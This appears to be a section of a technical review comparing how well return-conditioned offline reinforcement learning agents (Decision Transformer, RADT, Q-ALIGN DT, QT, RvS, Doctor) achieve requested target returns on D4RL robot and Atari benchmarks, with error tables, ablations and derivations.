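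RADT's error of 50.2 is harder to explain. A ceiling can't produce it, because even an agent that always matched RADT's highest score would have an error of only 30.2. An agent would have an error of 50 if it always scored about 9, or if it followed its targets up to 42 and then dropped to about 7 for every higher one. The second possibility would fit Tanaka and colleagues' error of 1.8, since none of their targets lay above the data. However, RADT did not break down on halfcheetah-medium, where a similar share of the targets is out of reach. Chance variation between training runs is also an unlikely explanation, because the standard error over five seeds is only 1.5. The two teams may have trained or run RADT in systematically different ways.

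On halfcheetah-medium, RADT's error of 25.2 is close to the lowest its ceiling allows. It did poorly on Tanaka and colleagues' grid, but that grid required much finer distinctions within a narrow band of returns. The error of 25.2 doesn't show precise control, because an agent that could reach only two levels, 0 and 42.8, would have an error of 26.3 on the wide grid, within one standard error of RADT's.

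Nearly all of Q-ALIGN DT's error on the same dataset also comes from targets above the highest return it can reach, which make 11.8 of its measured 12.4 unavoidable. The best episode in the data scored 45, and an agent that could not exceed 45 would have an error of at least 23.5. Q-ALIGN DT's lead over RADT on this dataset therefore comes mostly from reaching higher returns.

### The gap in the medium-expert data

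The halfcheetah medium-expert data allow a fairer comparison, because the agents can reach nearly the whole grid. The ceiling accounts for less than 3 points of any agent's error. The data have two peaks, at average scores of about 41 and 88.

Suppose an agent had only these two levels and always chose the one nearer to its target. It would switch at 64.5, halfway between them, and its error would be

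$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.41^3 + 2\times 0.235^3 + 0.12^3}{3}} = 17.9$$

DC's measured error is 17.9, RADT's is 17.6 and DT's is 19.8. Agents that have collapsed to the modes of their data would be expected to produce errors like these, though other response curves could give the same numbers. Tanaka and colleagues' results are somewhat more favourable to RADT. On their seven targets, an agent that can reach only two fixed performance levels has an error of at least 14.3 when the error is computed per episode. DC's error of 14.6 is just above that minimum, while RADT's 10.6 is almost two standard errors below it.

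Q-ALIGN DT's error of 1.2 (1.24 before rounding) is much smaller than the others. Its curve of averages must lie almost on the diagonal, even in the gap between the two peaks. The error is also too small for an agent that gambles between good and bad episodes. With 30 episodes per target, the spread $\sigma$ alone contributes $\sigma/\sqrt{30}$ to the measured error, so the typical spread can't be much above $1.24 \times \sqrt{30}$, or 6.8 points. The Gambling agent from the invented examples would show an error of about 7.5 from this noise. For hopper and walker2d, Q-ALIGN DT's errors range from 6.3 to 11.7, which doesn't rule out gambling because a gambling agent would do about as well.

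Yang and Zhang also tested whether agents trained on these data could run at a requested speed. The reward at each step is lower the further the robot's speed is from the requested speed and the more effort its joints use. The agents never saw this reward in training. Yang and Zhang found good target returns for the lowest and highest speeds by trial and interpolated between them for the other speeds. The table gives the average loss per step in the best episode at each requested speed, so lower is better.

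| Requested speed | DT | DC | RADT | QT | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The losses of DT and DC more than triple between speeds 6 and 7, then shrink towards 10. This is the expected pattern if they switched from the medium agent's gait to the expert's. The recorded medium agent earned about 4.8 points per step and the expert about 10.7. Their speeds were slightly higher than these figures because the reward in those data is speed minus a small penalty for effort. RADT's loss rises most sharply between speeds 8 and 9.

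Q-ALIGN DT has the lowest average loss, but DT, DC and RADT have slightly lower losses at a speed of 6, and RADT has lower losses at 7 and 8. Q-ALIGN DT's own losses are largest at 8 and 9, inside the gap. These larger losses could come partly from the choice of target returns, but the agent may also vary its speed within an episode. Yang and Zhang note that it sometimes earns much of its return late in the episode, so it can reach an intermediate return without holding an intermediate speed.

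In a second version of the test, with requested speeds between 0 and 3 and episodes of 200 steps, Q-ALIGN DT lost 0.7 per step, while DT, DC and RADT each lost about 3.8. If the requested speeds averaged 1.5 and these three agents always ran too fast, they ran at about 5, roughly the medium agent's speed.

### Agents trained to maximise value

QT, from *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds a term to the training objective that rewards actions with high estimated value. QCS, from *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also uses value estimates to push the agent towards better actions. Both still take a target return as input.

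QT and QCS follow the target return less closely than the original DT does. Their errors are larger than DT's on all six hopper and walker2d datasets, although for QCS the difference on walker2d-medium-replay is within the noise. Their average errors over all nine datasets are 34.2 and 32.8, both worse than the 28.9 that an agent would get by always scoring 50. The most extreme case is QT on walker2d-medium-expert, with an error of 63.7. If QT had earned its highest reported score of 112.6 at every target, its error would have been 68.9, so it must have overshot nearly every target.

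According to Yang and Zhang, these methods often push the agent towards the most valuable action regardless of the target, and it ends up reproducing only the high-return part of the data. This differs from the two-level pattern of DT and DC, because an agent that always performs at its best misses low targets as well as intermediate ones.

On halfcheetah-medium and medium-replay, QT and QCS appear no worse than DT. Their highest scores there are around 50, the level at which a flat curve has the lowest error, so their error is reasonably low even though they don't follow the target.

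Among the older agents, QT and QCS earned the highest returns. Their highest scores over the nine datasets sum to 809 and 812, compared with 740 for DC and 685 for DT. A developer choosing among these agents by score would therefore have picked one of the two that follow targets worst. Q-ALIGN DT also uses value estimates, but it has both the highest total (857) and the lowest average error, so value estimates do not necessarily make an agent follow targets poorly. Q-ALIGN DT uses them to put actions in the right order and stops correcting once the order is right.

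### Rankings that hold in both studies

Each team found that its own agent was the best, and neither result is fully independent evidence. Both teams used the official code for the older agents. Yang and Zhang adjusted Q-ALIGN DT's settings somewhat between datasets, though they say they did not search extensively.

The best-supported ranking is RADT above DT. Tanaka and colleagues found it on every robot dataset except halfcheetah-medium, where the two tied. Yang and Zhang, who had no stake in RADT, found it on eight of nine datasets, the exception being the unexplained halfcheetah result. RADT's lead over DC is less certain, because it holds on every dataset in Tanaka and colleagues' tables but on only six of nine in Yang and Zhang's, and some of those differences are tiny.

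Q-ALIGN DT's overall lead comes from one study. The halfcheetah-medium and medium-replay results overstate how much better it follows targets, because an agent with a higher ceiling also scores better on the grid. But it has the lowest error on all three walker2d datasets, where the ceiling matters much less, and its lead on halfcheetah-medium-expert is too large to attribute to the grid. The evidence favours RADT on two of the three hopper datasets.

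The low rank of QT and QCS also comes from a single study, by the makers of a competing agent. On hopper and walker2d, the errors of QT and QCS are mostly so much larger than DT's that a different grid of target returns that the agents can reach would probably not reverse the order. On halfcheetah-medium, the order of DT, DC, QT and QCS means very little, because their errors are within 1.2 points of one another and all close to what a flat curve would give.

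## Why agents ignore the target, and what repairs change

A return-conditioned agent learns by copying recorded actions, and it can often copy them well without using the return. In halfcheetah's medium-expert data, for example, the robot's speed a few steps into an episode probably reveals whether the medium agent or the expert is controlling it. The return label then adds little to what the state shows, and a model trained on these data may keep running at whatever speed it has reached. This explanation is plausible but hard to test directly, so researchers have instead looked inside the network and at how the return-to-go changes during an episode.

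### Where the Decision Transformer's attention goes

DT's input is a row of tokens, one each for the return-to-go, the state and the action of every recent step. With 20 steps of context there are 59 tokens, because the model has yet to choose the latest action. In an attention layer, the network computes three vectors from each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to $i$, and turns the results into scores that sum to 1:

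$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{\ell \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_\ell)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The output $z_i$ is an average of the value vectors, weighted by the scores. The model predicts the next action from the latest state token, so the target can affect the action only if information from the return tokens reaches that token. If all 59 tokens received equal attention, the 20 return tokens would get 34% of it.

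Tanaka and colleagues measured attention scores in the first attention layer of a Decision Transformer trained on ant-medium-replay. The latest state token attended mostly to other states and very little to returns. They concluded that information about the target nearly vanishes as it passes through the network.

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* also plots the return-to-go at every step, averaged over 100 episodes for each target. The return-to-go should reach zero at the end of the episode. DT's fell in an almost straight line and ended far below zero for every target, while the return-to-go of the paper's own agent, RADT, levelled off near zero.

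An agent can produce a straight line and still finish exactly on target. If asked for 2,000 points in 1,000 steps, for example, it could earn 2 points at every step. The problem is that DT kept earning at much the same rate after it had passed its target, when the return-to-go in its input was already negative.

DT may not have ignored the original request completely, because its error on this dataset is too small for a completely flat response curve. It may have used the target to choose a pace early on and then failed to adjust that pace as the return-to-go fell. The trace and the error table could also come from different trained copies.

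### What attention scores can prove

*Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar pattern on hopper-medium, with lower scores at the return tokens than at their neighbours. But a low score is weak evidence that an input doesn't matter. The score multiplies a value vector, so an input with a low score can still have a large effect if its vector is large. Later layers can also pick up return information that the first layer didn't.

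Other evidence suggests that DT's attention pattern may not matter much. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Lawson and Qureshi that replacing the attention parameters learned for one robot with those learned for another hardly reduces performance. They also trained a version in which the attention scores were free parameters instead of products of queries and keys. This version concentrated its attention on recent steps and scored far better than DT, so DT's more diffuse pattern comes partly from how the layer computes its scores.

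A more direct test is to change the return input and measure how the score changes. When Kim and colleagues set the return tokens to zero during play on hopper-medium, DT's score fell only slightly, while the score of their own agent, DC, fell by more than 40%. DC depends on its return input, yet Yang and Zhang measured nearly the same target error for the two agents on this dataset (16.0 for DC and 16.1 for DT). So an agent may rely heavily on the return input and still fail to earn the return it was asked for.

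### RADT: making the return harder to ignore

Pei and colleagues use a verifier to select among a model's outputs, whereas Tanaka and colleagues change the network itself. Their model, RADT, separates the returns from the states and actions, then combines them in two ways.

In the part they call the Sequence Return Aligner, each state or action token supplies the query, but only return tokens supply keys and values. All the attention therefore goes to returns. The network adds the result $z$ to the original token $x$, with a learned adjustment $\lambda$ for every feature ($\otimes$ means multiplying feature by feature):

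$$x' = x + (1+\lambda)\otimes z$$

The other part, the Stepwise Return Aligner, uses only the return-to-go from the token's own time step. A small network turns that number into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for every feature:

$$x' = (1+\gamma)\otimes \text{norm}(x) + \beta$$

Here $\text{norm}(x)$ is the token after the network has standardised its features. A feature with the value 0.5 becomes 0.8 if $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = -0.2$, and becomes 0 if $\gamma = -1$ and $\beta = 0$. The return can therefore amplify or suppress any part of the state. The two research groups from 2019 had used multiplication for the same purpose.

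RADT's training objective is still pure imitation, with no term for the achieved return. The additions increase training time only modestly, from 363 to 466 seconds for 10,000 iterations.

Tanaka and colleagues removed parts of RADT to see how much each contributes. The table gives the target error as a fraction of DT's error on the same task. The robot results use medium-replay data.

| Task | Full RADT | Stepwise part only | Sequence part only | Sequence part without $\lambda$ |
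|---|---|---|---|---|
| ant | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| halfcheetah | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| hopper | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| walker2d | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Pong | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Qbert | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Seaquest | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

How the network combines the return with the state seems to matter more than how much attention the return gets. The version of RADT in the last column gives the returns their own attention layer and simply adds the result to the token. If a shortage of attention were the main problem, as originally diagnosed, this should have removed most of the error, but it removed only 1% to 26% on the robots. The learned scaling made a much bigger difference in ant and halfcheetah.

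On the robots, the stepwise part alone produces most of the improvement. Adding the sequence part helps a little on all four, but by no more than about 1.2 standard errors on any. It helps more in Pong and Seaquest, and Tanaka and colleagues suggest this is because Atari rewards often come long after the actions that earned them.

*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* gives a theoretical reason why older returns-to-go should matter little. Successive returns-to-go differ only by a past reward. Under the usual assumptions, past rewards add no information about the present state beyond what the observations and actions provide, so the model needs only the latest return-to-go. Blocking the older returns-to-go changed DT's scores on nine robot datasets by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. Using the latest return-to-go to scale and shift the features behind the predicted action,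 much as RADT's stepwise part does, raised all nine scores, by 31.1 points on hopper-medium and by 0.5 to 10.7 on the rest. The agents were trying to do as well as possible, so these scores don't show whether the change helps an agent meet lower targets.

### Q-ALIGN DT: penalising the wrong order

Yang and Zhang changed the training objective. Their method needs a critic, a second network that estimates how much return will follow an action in a given state (with later rewards counting slightly less). For each recorded segment, training proceeds as follows:

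1. The model predicts an action $\hat a$ from the true returns-to-go.
2. The program adds one random number $\delta$ to all the returns-to-go in the segment, and the model predicts another action, $\hat a^{\delta}$.
3. The critic estimates the value of both actions, $Q(s,\hat a)$ and $Q(s,\hat a^{\delta})$.
4. If the target went up but the value went down, or the reverse, the program adds a penalty equal to the difference between the values. Otherwise the penalty is zero.

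The full objective is

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda_e \sum \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\,\big(Q(s,\hat a^{\delta})-Q(s,\hat a)\big)<0\big]\;\big|Q(s,\hat a^{\delta})-Q(s,\hat a)\big|$$

where $\lambda_e$ sets the weight of the penalty and the sum runs over the steps of the segment. Suppose the critic values the original action at 50, and $\delta$ is positive. If the new action is worth 47, the penalty is 3. If it is worth 51 or 90, there is no penalty.

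Yang and Zhang also tried rewarding the model for widening the gap when the order was already right. This reduced the highest score on hopper-medium from 102.5 to 42.9 and on walker2d-medium from 95.1 to 14.3. They think the extra pressure drives the model towards actions for which the critic's estimates are unreliable.

The random changes to the target are large. In hopper, their standard deviation is 10,000 points, about three times the gap between the random and expert returns, and only about one change in 40 is smaller than a tenth of that gap. In halfcheetah, the standard deviation is 15,000 points, and about one change in 15 is smaller than a tenth of the corresponding gap. Most comparisons are therefore between a real target and one that is far higher or lower, and few directly teach the model to distinguish 50 from 60 on the normalised scale.

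### The monotone-policy theorem

Yang and Zhang's theoretical argument is that fewer policies remain if the order has to be right. Let there be $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $|G|$ target levels. An unrestricted deterministic policy can choose any action for each combination of state and target, so there are $|A|^{|S||G|}$ such policies. A monotone policy must choose actions whose values never fall as the target rises, which leaves

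$$|\Pi_{\text{mono}}| = \binom{|G|+|A|-1}{|G|}^{|S|}$$

and gives the bound in their theorem:

$$\ln|\Pi_{\text{mono}}| \le |S||G|\left(\ln\frac{|G|+|A|-1}{|G|} + 1\right)$$

With 10 actions and seven targets, each state has 10 million unrestricted choices but only 11,440 monotone ones.

The number of policies appears in the finite-data bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, described earlier, as the fourth root of its logarithm. In the example, the term containing it falls by only about 13%, and with 1,000 actions it falls by about 5%. The theorem therefore explains at most a small part of the improvement in the measured errors.

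It also assumes finite sets of states and actions, but the robots' actions are continuous. To show that the number of actions stops mattering, Yang and Zhang further assume that only a limited number of actions share any one value, and that there are about as many distinct values as target levels. A smaller set of policies is useful only if it still contains a good one. Training discourages violations of the order but does not rule them out.

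### Why the right order can bring the right return

An agent that chooses the same action at every target never violates the order that the penalty enforces, so the penalty alone can't produce calibration. The imitation objective supplies the scale by tying the returns in the data to the actions that produced them. At targets between those returns, a monotone policy could still switch abruptly from one gait to another.

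The feedback from the return-to-go could explain why whole episodes nevertheless come out close to the target. For example, a hypothetical robot has only two gaits, which earn 5 and 11 points per step. It uses the fast gait whenever it needs more than 8 points per step to reach its target. Asked for 7,000 points in 1,000 steps, it needs 7 per step, so it starts with the slow gait. After 333 steps it needs 8 per step, and from then on it alternates between the two gaits and finishes at about 7,000. Asked for 9,000, it starts with the fast gait and finishes at about 9,000. The same rule works for every target from 5,000 to 11,000.

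If the rule is reversed, a robot asked for 9,000 points starts slowly, falls behind, needs even more points per step and therefore stays slow, finishing with 5,000. The reversed rule enlarges errors that the correct rule would reduce. A real robot can't switch gaits so freely, and Yang and Zhang did not test this explanation. The explanation does fit DT's traces on ant-medium-replay, where the pace hardly changed as the return-to-go fell.

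### Which parts of Q-ALIGN DT reduce the error

Q-ALIGN DT also contains a small convolution, which mixes each token with the five before it. The table separates the convolution's effect from that of the order penalty, using root mean squared errors on the D4RL scale, averaged over three robots and three training seeds.

| Data | DT | DT + convolution | DT + order penalty | Q-ALIGN DT | Q-ALIGN DT, critic fixed |
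|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium-replay | 20.3 | 18.1 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 24.5 |
| medium | 25.3 | 20.3 | 14.2 | 9.2 | 28.0 |
| medium-expert | 18.5 | 19.4 | 10.7 | 6.8 | 16.9 |

Averaged over the three rows, the convolution alone reduces DT's error by 2.1 points and the penalty alone by 8.6. Some of the penalty's benefit comes from raising the highest return the agent can reach. On halfcheetah-medium, increasing the penalty weight from 0 to 5 raises the score from 42.8 to 65.5. The higher score alone would cut the unavoidable error on Yang and Zhang's wide grid from 25.0 to 11.7, according to the ceiling formula used for the benchmark comparison. The convolution has almost no effect on the highest scores, so its contribution must come from making the agent follow the target more closely.

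If the critic's training ends before the model's begins, the error rises on all three kinds of data (last column of the table), and on medium and medium-replay it is higher than the original DT's. An order penalty based on a poor critic can therefore be worse than no penalty.

### The critic's target offset and failure at low targets

In the full method, the critic keeps learning as the model trains. It estimates the value of an action as the reward that follows plus the value of the model's next action. The program raises the target by a fixed offset for that next action, so the critic learns how much an action is worth when the agent then performs better than the recording. Yang and Zhang show that, under idealised conditions, an offset of zero yields values close to those of the recorded behaviour, and a very large offset yields the values of the best policy that the data support.

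An experiment on halfcheetah-medium tested offsets from 0 to 10,000 points of return. Larger offsets generally raised the best score and slightly increased the target error. The error also rose as the offset approached zero, mostly because of failures at low targets.

A fixed critic produced the same failures. On walker2d-medium and halfcheetah-medium, agents asked for low returns collapsed within the first few steps and earned almost nothing, so a user who wanted a slow, steady robot would get one that falls over. The agents responded to the target only once it exceeded a threshold. Yang and Zhang attribute this to low returns coming from many different behaviours with similar values, which prevents the critic from providing clear guidance. The penalty also can't exclude this kind of failure, because earning nothing at a low target and more at a higher one is the correct order.

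The penalty also depends on rewards that let the critic rank actions. The rank correlation between the critic's estimates and the actual returns was 0.94 in hopper-medium, but only 0.26 in a maze task that rewards the robot only for reaching its goal. Yang and Zhang regard such tasks as a limitation of their method.

### The same return from different behaviour

Yang and Zhang found that Q-ALIGN DT's average speed rises with its target in both halfcheetah and ant-medium. The target therefore changes the robot's behavior as well as its score.

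The speed traces from agents trained on halfcheetah-medium-expert show that the robot's speed changes during an episode and that it may earn much of its return late. A robot asked for 8,000 points could earn 8 per step throughout, or 5 per step in the first half and 11 in the second. Either way, its return would match the target exactly. Each trace is an average of 30 episodes, so a gradual change in the trace could hide sudden changes that happen at different times in individual episodes.

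This matters if the user wants a particular speed. In a hypothetical task with no penalty for effort, a robot that alternates between speeds of 5 and 11 averages the requested speed of 8 but is always 3 away from it.

Yang and Zhang's low-speed test uses the HalfCheetah-vel benchmark, in which the return is the negative of the total loss over 200 steps. Q-ALIGN DT, trained only on the ordinary medium-expert data, had an average return of −142.3, compared with −754.7 for RADT and −756.7 for DC. Methods trained on the speed task itself had returns between −273.6 and −38.6.

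As in the high-speed test, Yang and Zhang first had to find good targets for the slowest and fastest speeds by trial. The penalty for effort depends on how the robot runs, so no one can calculate the right target in advance. They tried 40 targets for each agent. They call the result zero-shot transfer because the model gets no further training, but it requires trial runs in the new task. With only five trial targets, Q-ALIGN DT's return was −158.5.

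If the requested speeds were spread evenly from 0 to 3, a robot that stood still would have a return of −300, and one that always ran at 1.5 would have −150 before the penalty for effort. RADT and DC did much worse than standing still. Q-ALIGN DT could run slowly, but its return is close to what a robot would get by always running at one well-chosen speed, so its average return is weak evidence that it can tell one slow speed from another.

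## Targets that the training data hardly cover

The theory gives no useful guarantee for targets that few recorded episodes reached. Experimenters have tried such targets both in gaps between two common levels of performance and above the best episode in the data.

### Two levels in the data, two levels in the curve

The clearest published case of collapse to modes is in *RvS* (2021). Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers instead of a transformer. The network receives the target as the average reward still needed per remaining step, so a request for 3,000 points over 1,000 steps becomes 3. They trained this agent, also called RvS, on walker2d's medium-expert data and then ran it at a range of targets.

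The policy achieved returns only near the two levels in the data, where the medium agent averages 62 on the D4RL scale and the expert averages 107. A target of 100 produced a return of 70, and a target of 110 produced 105. Emmons and colleagues concluded that the policy cannot interpolate between the two levels and in effect imitates a subset of the recorded episodes.

When asked for 100, the agent performed at the lower of its two levels and missed the target by 30 points. At the upper level, it would have missed by about 5. Emmons and colleagues remark that nobody could have known this in advance, and they tuned the target separately for each task.

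The position of the jump may also vary between training runs. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, retrained RvS on the same dataset, asked it for the expert's return and got an average of 102.2. If they took the expert's return to be 100 on the D4RL scale, their agents had already reached the upper level at that target, while the 2021 agent was still at the lower one.

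Newer agents do better on this dataset. An agent that had only the levels 62 and 107 and always chose the one nearer the target would have a root mean squared error of 29.5 on Yang and Zhang's grid from 0 to 100, mostly because of the low targets. If it could also fall over at once and earn nothing, it would have three levels and an error of 16.5. Yang and Zhang measured errors of 18.9 for DT, 13.6 for DC, 10.2 for RADT and 6.8 for Q-ALIGN DT. Three levels could therefore explain DT's result. The other agents must have reached more levels, or switched at random between a few so that their averages came closer to the target.

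### Requests above the best recorded episode

Nguyen and colleagues studied high targets because users often want an agent to outperform its training data. On walker2d's medium-replay data, RvS's score dropped quickly once the target passed a certain point. It didn't drop this way on the medium or medium-expert data, and DT's score didn't on any of the three datasets.

The next table combines their scores with those of Emmons and colleagues, whose tuned targets were 40 for halfcheetah and 90 for the other two robots. CWBC is a repair that Nguyen and colleagues propose. All scores, and the returns of the best recorded episodes, are on the D4RL scale.

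| Dataset | Best recorded episode | RvS, tuned target | RvS, expert's return as target | DT, expert's return as target | RvS with CWBC, expert's return as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah, medium | 45 | 41.6 | 16.2 | 42.5 | 42.2 |
| halfcheetah, medium-replay | 42 | 38.0 | −0.4 | 34.5 | 40.4 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 99 | 73.5 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 87.7 |
| walker2d, medium-replay | 90 | 60.6 | 54.0 | 53.4 | 72.8 |

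On halfcheetah-medium-replay, RvS performed well when asked for a return of 40 but no better than random when asked for the expert's return. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of medium-replay data, in which most episodes earn little. But RvS also lost more than half its score on halfcheetah-medium, where nearly all episodes earn about the same return. The distance between the target and the returns in the data probably matters too. The expert's return is more than twice the best return in either halfcheetah dataset, but close to the best return in the hopper and walker2d data.

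Nguyen and colleagues suspected that DT is stable because it can ignore returns absent from its training data. In DT, returns and states are separate tokens, so the attention layers can ignore the return tokens. To test this explanation, they built DT-Concat, which joins each return to its state in a single token. Over ten training seeds, DT-Concat's score correlated strongly with the target and fell quickly once the target left the range of the data. They regard these results as confirming their explanation.

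The test shows that DT's stability depends on keeping the return separate, but not how the unmodified DT responds to an excessive target. DT must respond to its target in some settings, because Tanaka and colleagues measured errors of only 7 to 12 points for the three planar robots on medium-replay data. It might perform as well as it can for any very high target, which would produce the same flat curve. But when Kim and colleagues set the return tokens to zero in their hopper experiment, DT's score hardly fell, which better fits the original suspicion that DT ignores its target.

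DT-Concat also suggests an explanation for RADT's strange error of 50.2 on halfcheetah-medium-replay in Yang and Zhang's study. Like DT-Concat, RADT makes the return hard to ignore, so it may have broken down at high targets. An agent that followed every target up to 42 and earned nothing at higher ones would have an error of 55.6 on their grid. This is only a guess, and RADT's result on halfcheetah-medium counts against it, because RvS broke down on that dataset too but RADT's result was ordinary.

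CWBC teaches an agent to treat an excessive target as a request for its best. For recorded episodes in the top 5% by return, the program raises the return labels by a random amount, enough to lift the first label at least to the best return in the data. It then trains the network to choose the recorded actions anyway. The program also changes how often it draws each episode. It sorts the episodes into 20 bins by return and draws from bin $b$ with probability

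$$P(b) \propto \frac{f_b}{f_b+\lambda}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^{\star}-\bar r_b}{\kappa}\right)$$

where $f_b$ is the bin's share of the episodes, $\bar r_b$ its average return and $r^{\star}$ the best return in the data. Over nine robot datasets, the two changes raised the average score of RvS from 64.6 to 76.5.

Nguyen and colleagues wanted the agent's score to stay high when the target is out of reach, even if it doesn't match the target. CWBC therefore flattens the response curve above the data, so the curve departs from the diagonal, where achieved and requested returns are equal. Its effect on intermediate targets is harder to predict. With their setting of $\lambda = 0.01$, the fraction in the formula is 0.5 for a bin with 1% of the episodes and 0.98 for a bin with 50%, so rare returns gain a lot of weight relative to their share of the episodes. This should help an agent learn a middle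 level that few episodes cover. But the exponential favours high returns, and a bin whose average lies $2\kappa$ below the best return keeps only 14% of its weight.

Replacing every excessive target with the best return in the data would be a simpler fix, but Nguyen and colleagues found no fixed replacement that suited RvS on all three walker2d datasets. RvS did best on the medium dataset when asked for 80% of the best recorded return, and on the other two when asked for 100%.

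### Doctor: checking an action before taking it

Pei and colleagues published a paper on an agent called Doctor in August 2025 and revised it in June 2026. RADT and Q-ALIGN DT try to learn a better policy during training, whereas Doctor also corrects the policy's choices while the agent runs.

Doctor trains a transformer on four-step sequences. It hides between 60% and 100% of each sequence, and the transformer fills in the missing returns, states and actions. Pei and colleagues expect this practice to help with returns that are rare in the data. The same network learns to estimate the value of each action. These estimates lean towards the better outcomes in the data because the training objective penalises underestimates more than overestimates.

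At every step of an episode, Doctor then does the following:

1. It draws 300 returns at random from a narrow range around the current return-to-go. The range extends 5% of the best recorded return to either side.
2. It gives each of these returns to the model in place of the real one, and the model proposes an action for each.
3. It estimates the value of each proposed action.
4. It carries out the action whose estimated value is closest to the real return-to-go.
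5. It subtracts the reward, divides by a discount factor of 0.99 and starts again.

If the agent still has 50 points to earn and the proposals have estimated values of 41, 46 and 58, Doctor takes the action valued at 46. When the target exceeds anything the agent can earn, the same rule selects the proposal with the highest estimated value. The extra work takes little time because the model processes all the proposals together. Pei and colleagues measured 0.013 seconds per step for Doctor, compared with 0.010 for DT.

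### An error bound for one decision

The value-level error of a decision, the distance between the target and the chosen action's true value, has a simple upper limit. Let $g$ be the return still to earn, $a_1, \dots, a_N$ the proposed actions and $Q^*(a_i)$ the true value of each. The coverage gap $\eta$ is the distance from the target to the best proposal:

$$\eta = \min_i \lvert g - Q^*(a_i)\rvert$$

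Suppose the estimates $\hat q_i$ are never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_Q$. Let $a_k$ be the action Doctor selects and $a_j$ the proposal that is truly closest to the target. Then

$$\lvert g - Q^*(a_k)\rvert \;\le\; \lvert g-\hat q_k\rvert + \varepsilon_Q \;\le\; \lvert g-\hat q_j\rvert + \varepsilon_Q \;\le\; \eta + 2\varepsilon_Q$$

The middle step holds because Doctor chose $a_k$ for having the estimate closest to the target. The verifier's error counts twice because it can make the selected action look closer to the target than it is and the best proposal look farther away. If the coverage gap is 4 points and the estimates are off by up to 3, the selected action's value is within 10 points of the target.

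This limit applies to a single decision, not to a whole episode, as the four-step button game from the theory section shows. The values assume the best possible play afterwards, so pressing at the first step has a value of 4 and waiting has a value of 3. When the target is 2 points, waiting is the closer choice but still misses by 1. An agent with perfect estimates nevertheless finishes on exactly 2 points, because it waits twice and then presses twice.

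Conversely, an agent can make a first decision with no error and still miss its target. An agent asked for 50 points may take an action worth exactly 50, then arrive in a state where the model never proposes the move that earns those points. The episode then misses the target by up to 50. The bound applies again at the new state, but with a new coverage gap, which may be large even if the first decision was accurate.

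Extra proposals shrink the gap only if their values differ. If the values were independent and evenly distributed over a range of 20 points centred on the target, the expected gap would be 3.3 points with two proposals and 0.03 with 300. If every proposal were one of two gaits, 300 proposals would be hardly better than two. This is a real possibility in halfcheetah's medium-expert data. For a target of 8,000, Doctor would start by drawing returns between about 7,440 and 8,560, and few if any recorded episodes have a total return in that range. The network would have to generalise to produce any intermediate gait.

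### Removing the best episodes

To test targets outside the data, Pei and colleagues removed the highest-return episodes from hopper's medium-replay data and trained Doctor on the rest. They then asked for a wide range of returns, including some above the highest return left in the data, and ran ten episodes per test for each of five training seeds. They compared Doctor with DT, QT and MTM, which uses a masked transformer like Doctor's but has no value check.

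Doctor's curves stayed closest to the diagonal and continued along it some way past the return of the best remaining episode. MTM was closer to the diagonal than DT or QT, so part of Doctor's advantage comes from the type of transformer. When Pei and colleagues removed only the top 5% of walker2d episodes, DT and MTM became much worse at matching their targets, both within the range of the remaining data and beyond it. QT still earned high returns on walker2d but missed intermediate targets.

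Removing the highest-return episodes mainly tests extrapolation, because it lowers the maximum return in the data but leaves the middling episodes in place. A direct test of a gap would remove all episodes with returns in a middle range, say 40 to 60, and then ask the agent for 50.

Pei and colleagues also tested Doctor with 2, 5, 10, 100 and 300 proposals on the hopper data, with the top 10% of episodes removed. With two proposals, Doctor followed its target poorly, much like an ordinary return-conditioned agent, and the match improved as the number of proposals rose. In the revised paper, they caution that this trend doesn't prove that the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

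### Which part of Doctor reduces the error

Pei and colleagues removed Doctor's two main components one at a time and measured the mean absolute error over several targets, using medium data and three training seeds.

| Dataset | Without random masking | Without the value check | Full Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah | 32.3 ± 4.6 | 26.2 ± 5.1 | 16.2 ± 5.8 |
| hopper | 14.5 ± 2.4 | 12.9 ± 2.7 | 10.4 ± 3.3 |
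| walker2d | 24.1 ± 6.6 | 28.6 ± 7.3 | 12.0 ± 8.1 |

The value check matters most on walker2d, where it more than halves the error. On hopper, the improvement is within the noise.

The reported errors appear to be on a scale where the highest target is 100. On the D4RL scale, the halfcheetah targets would range only from 2 to 45, and an agent that always earned QT's best score would have an error of about 24. But Pei and colleagues list 30.5 for QT. If the highest target is 100, an agent that always earns the middle return has an error of 25 to 29, depending on the number of targets. Without the value check, Doctor does no better than such an agent on halfcheetah and walker2d.

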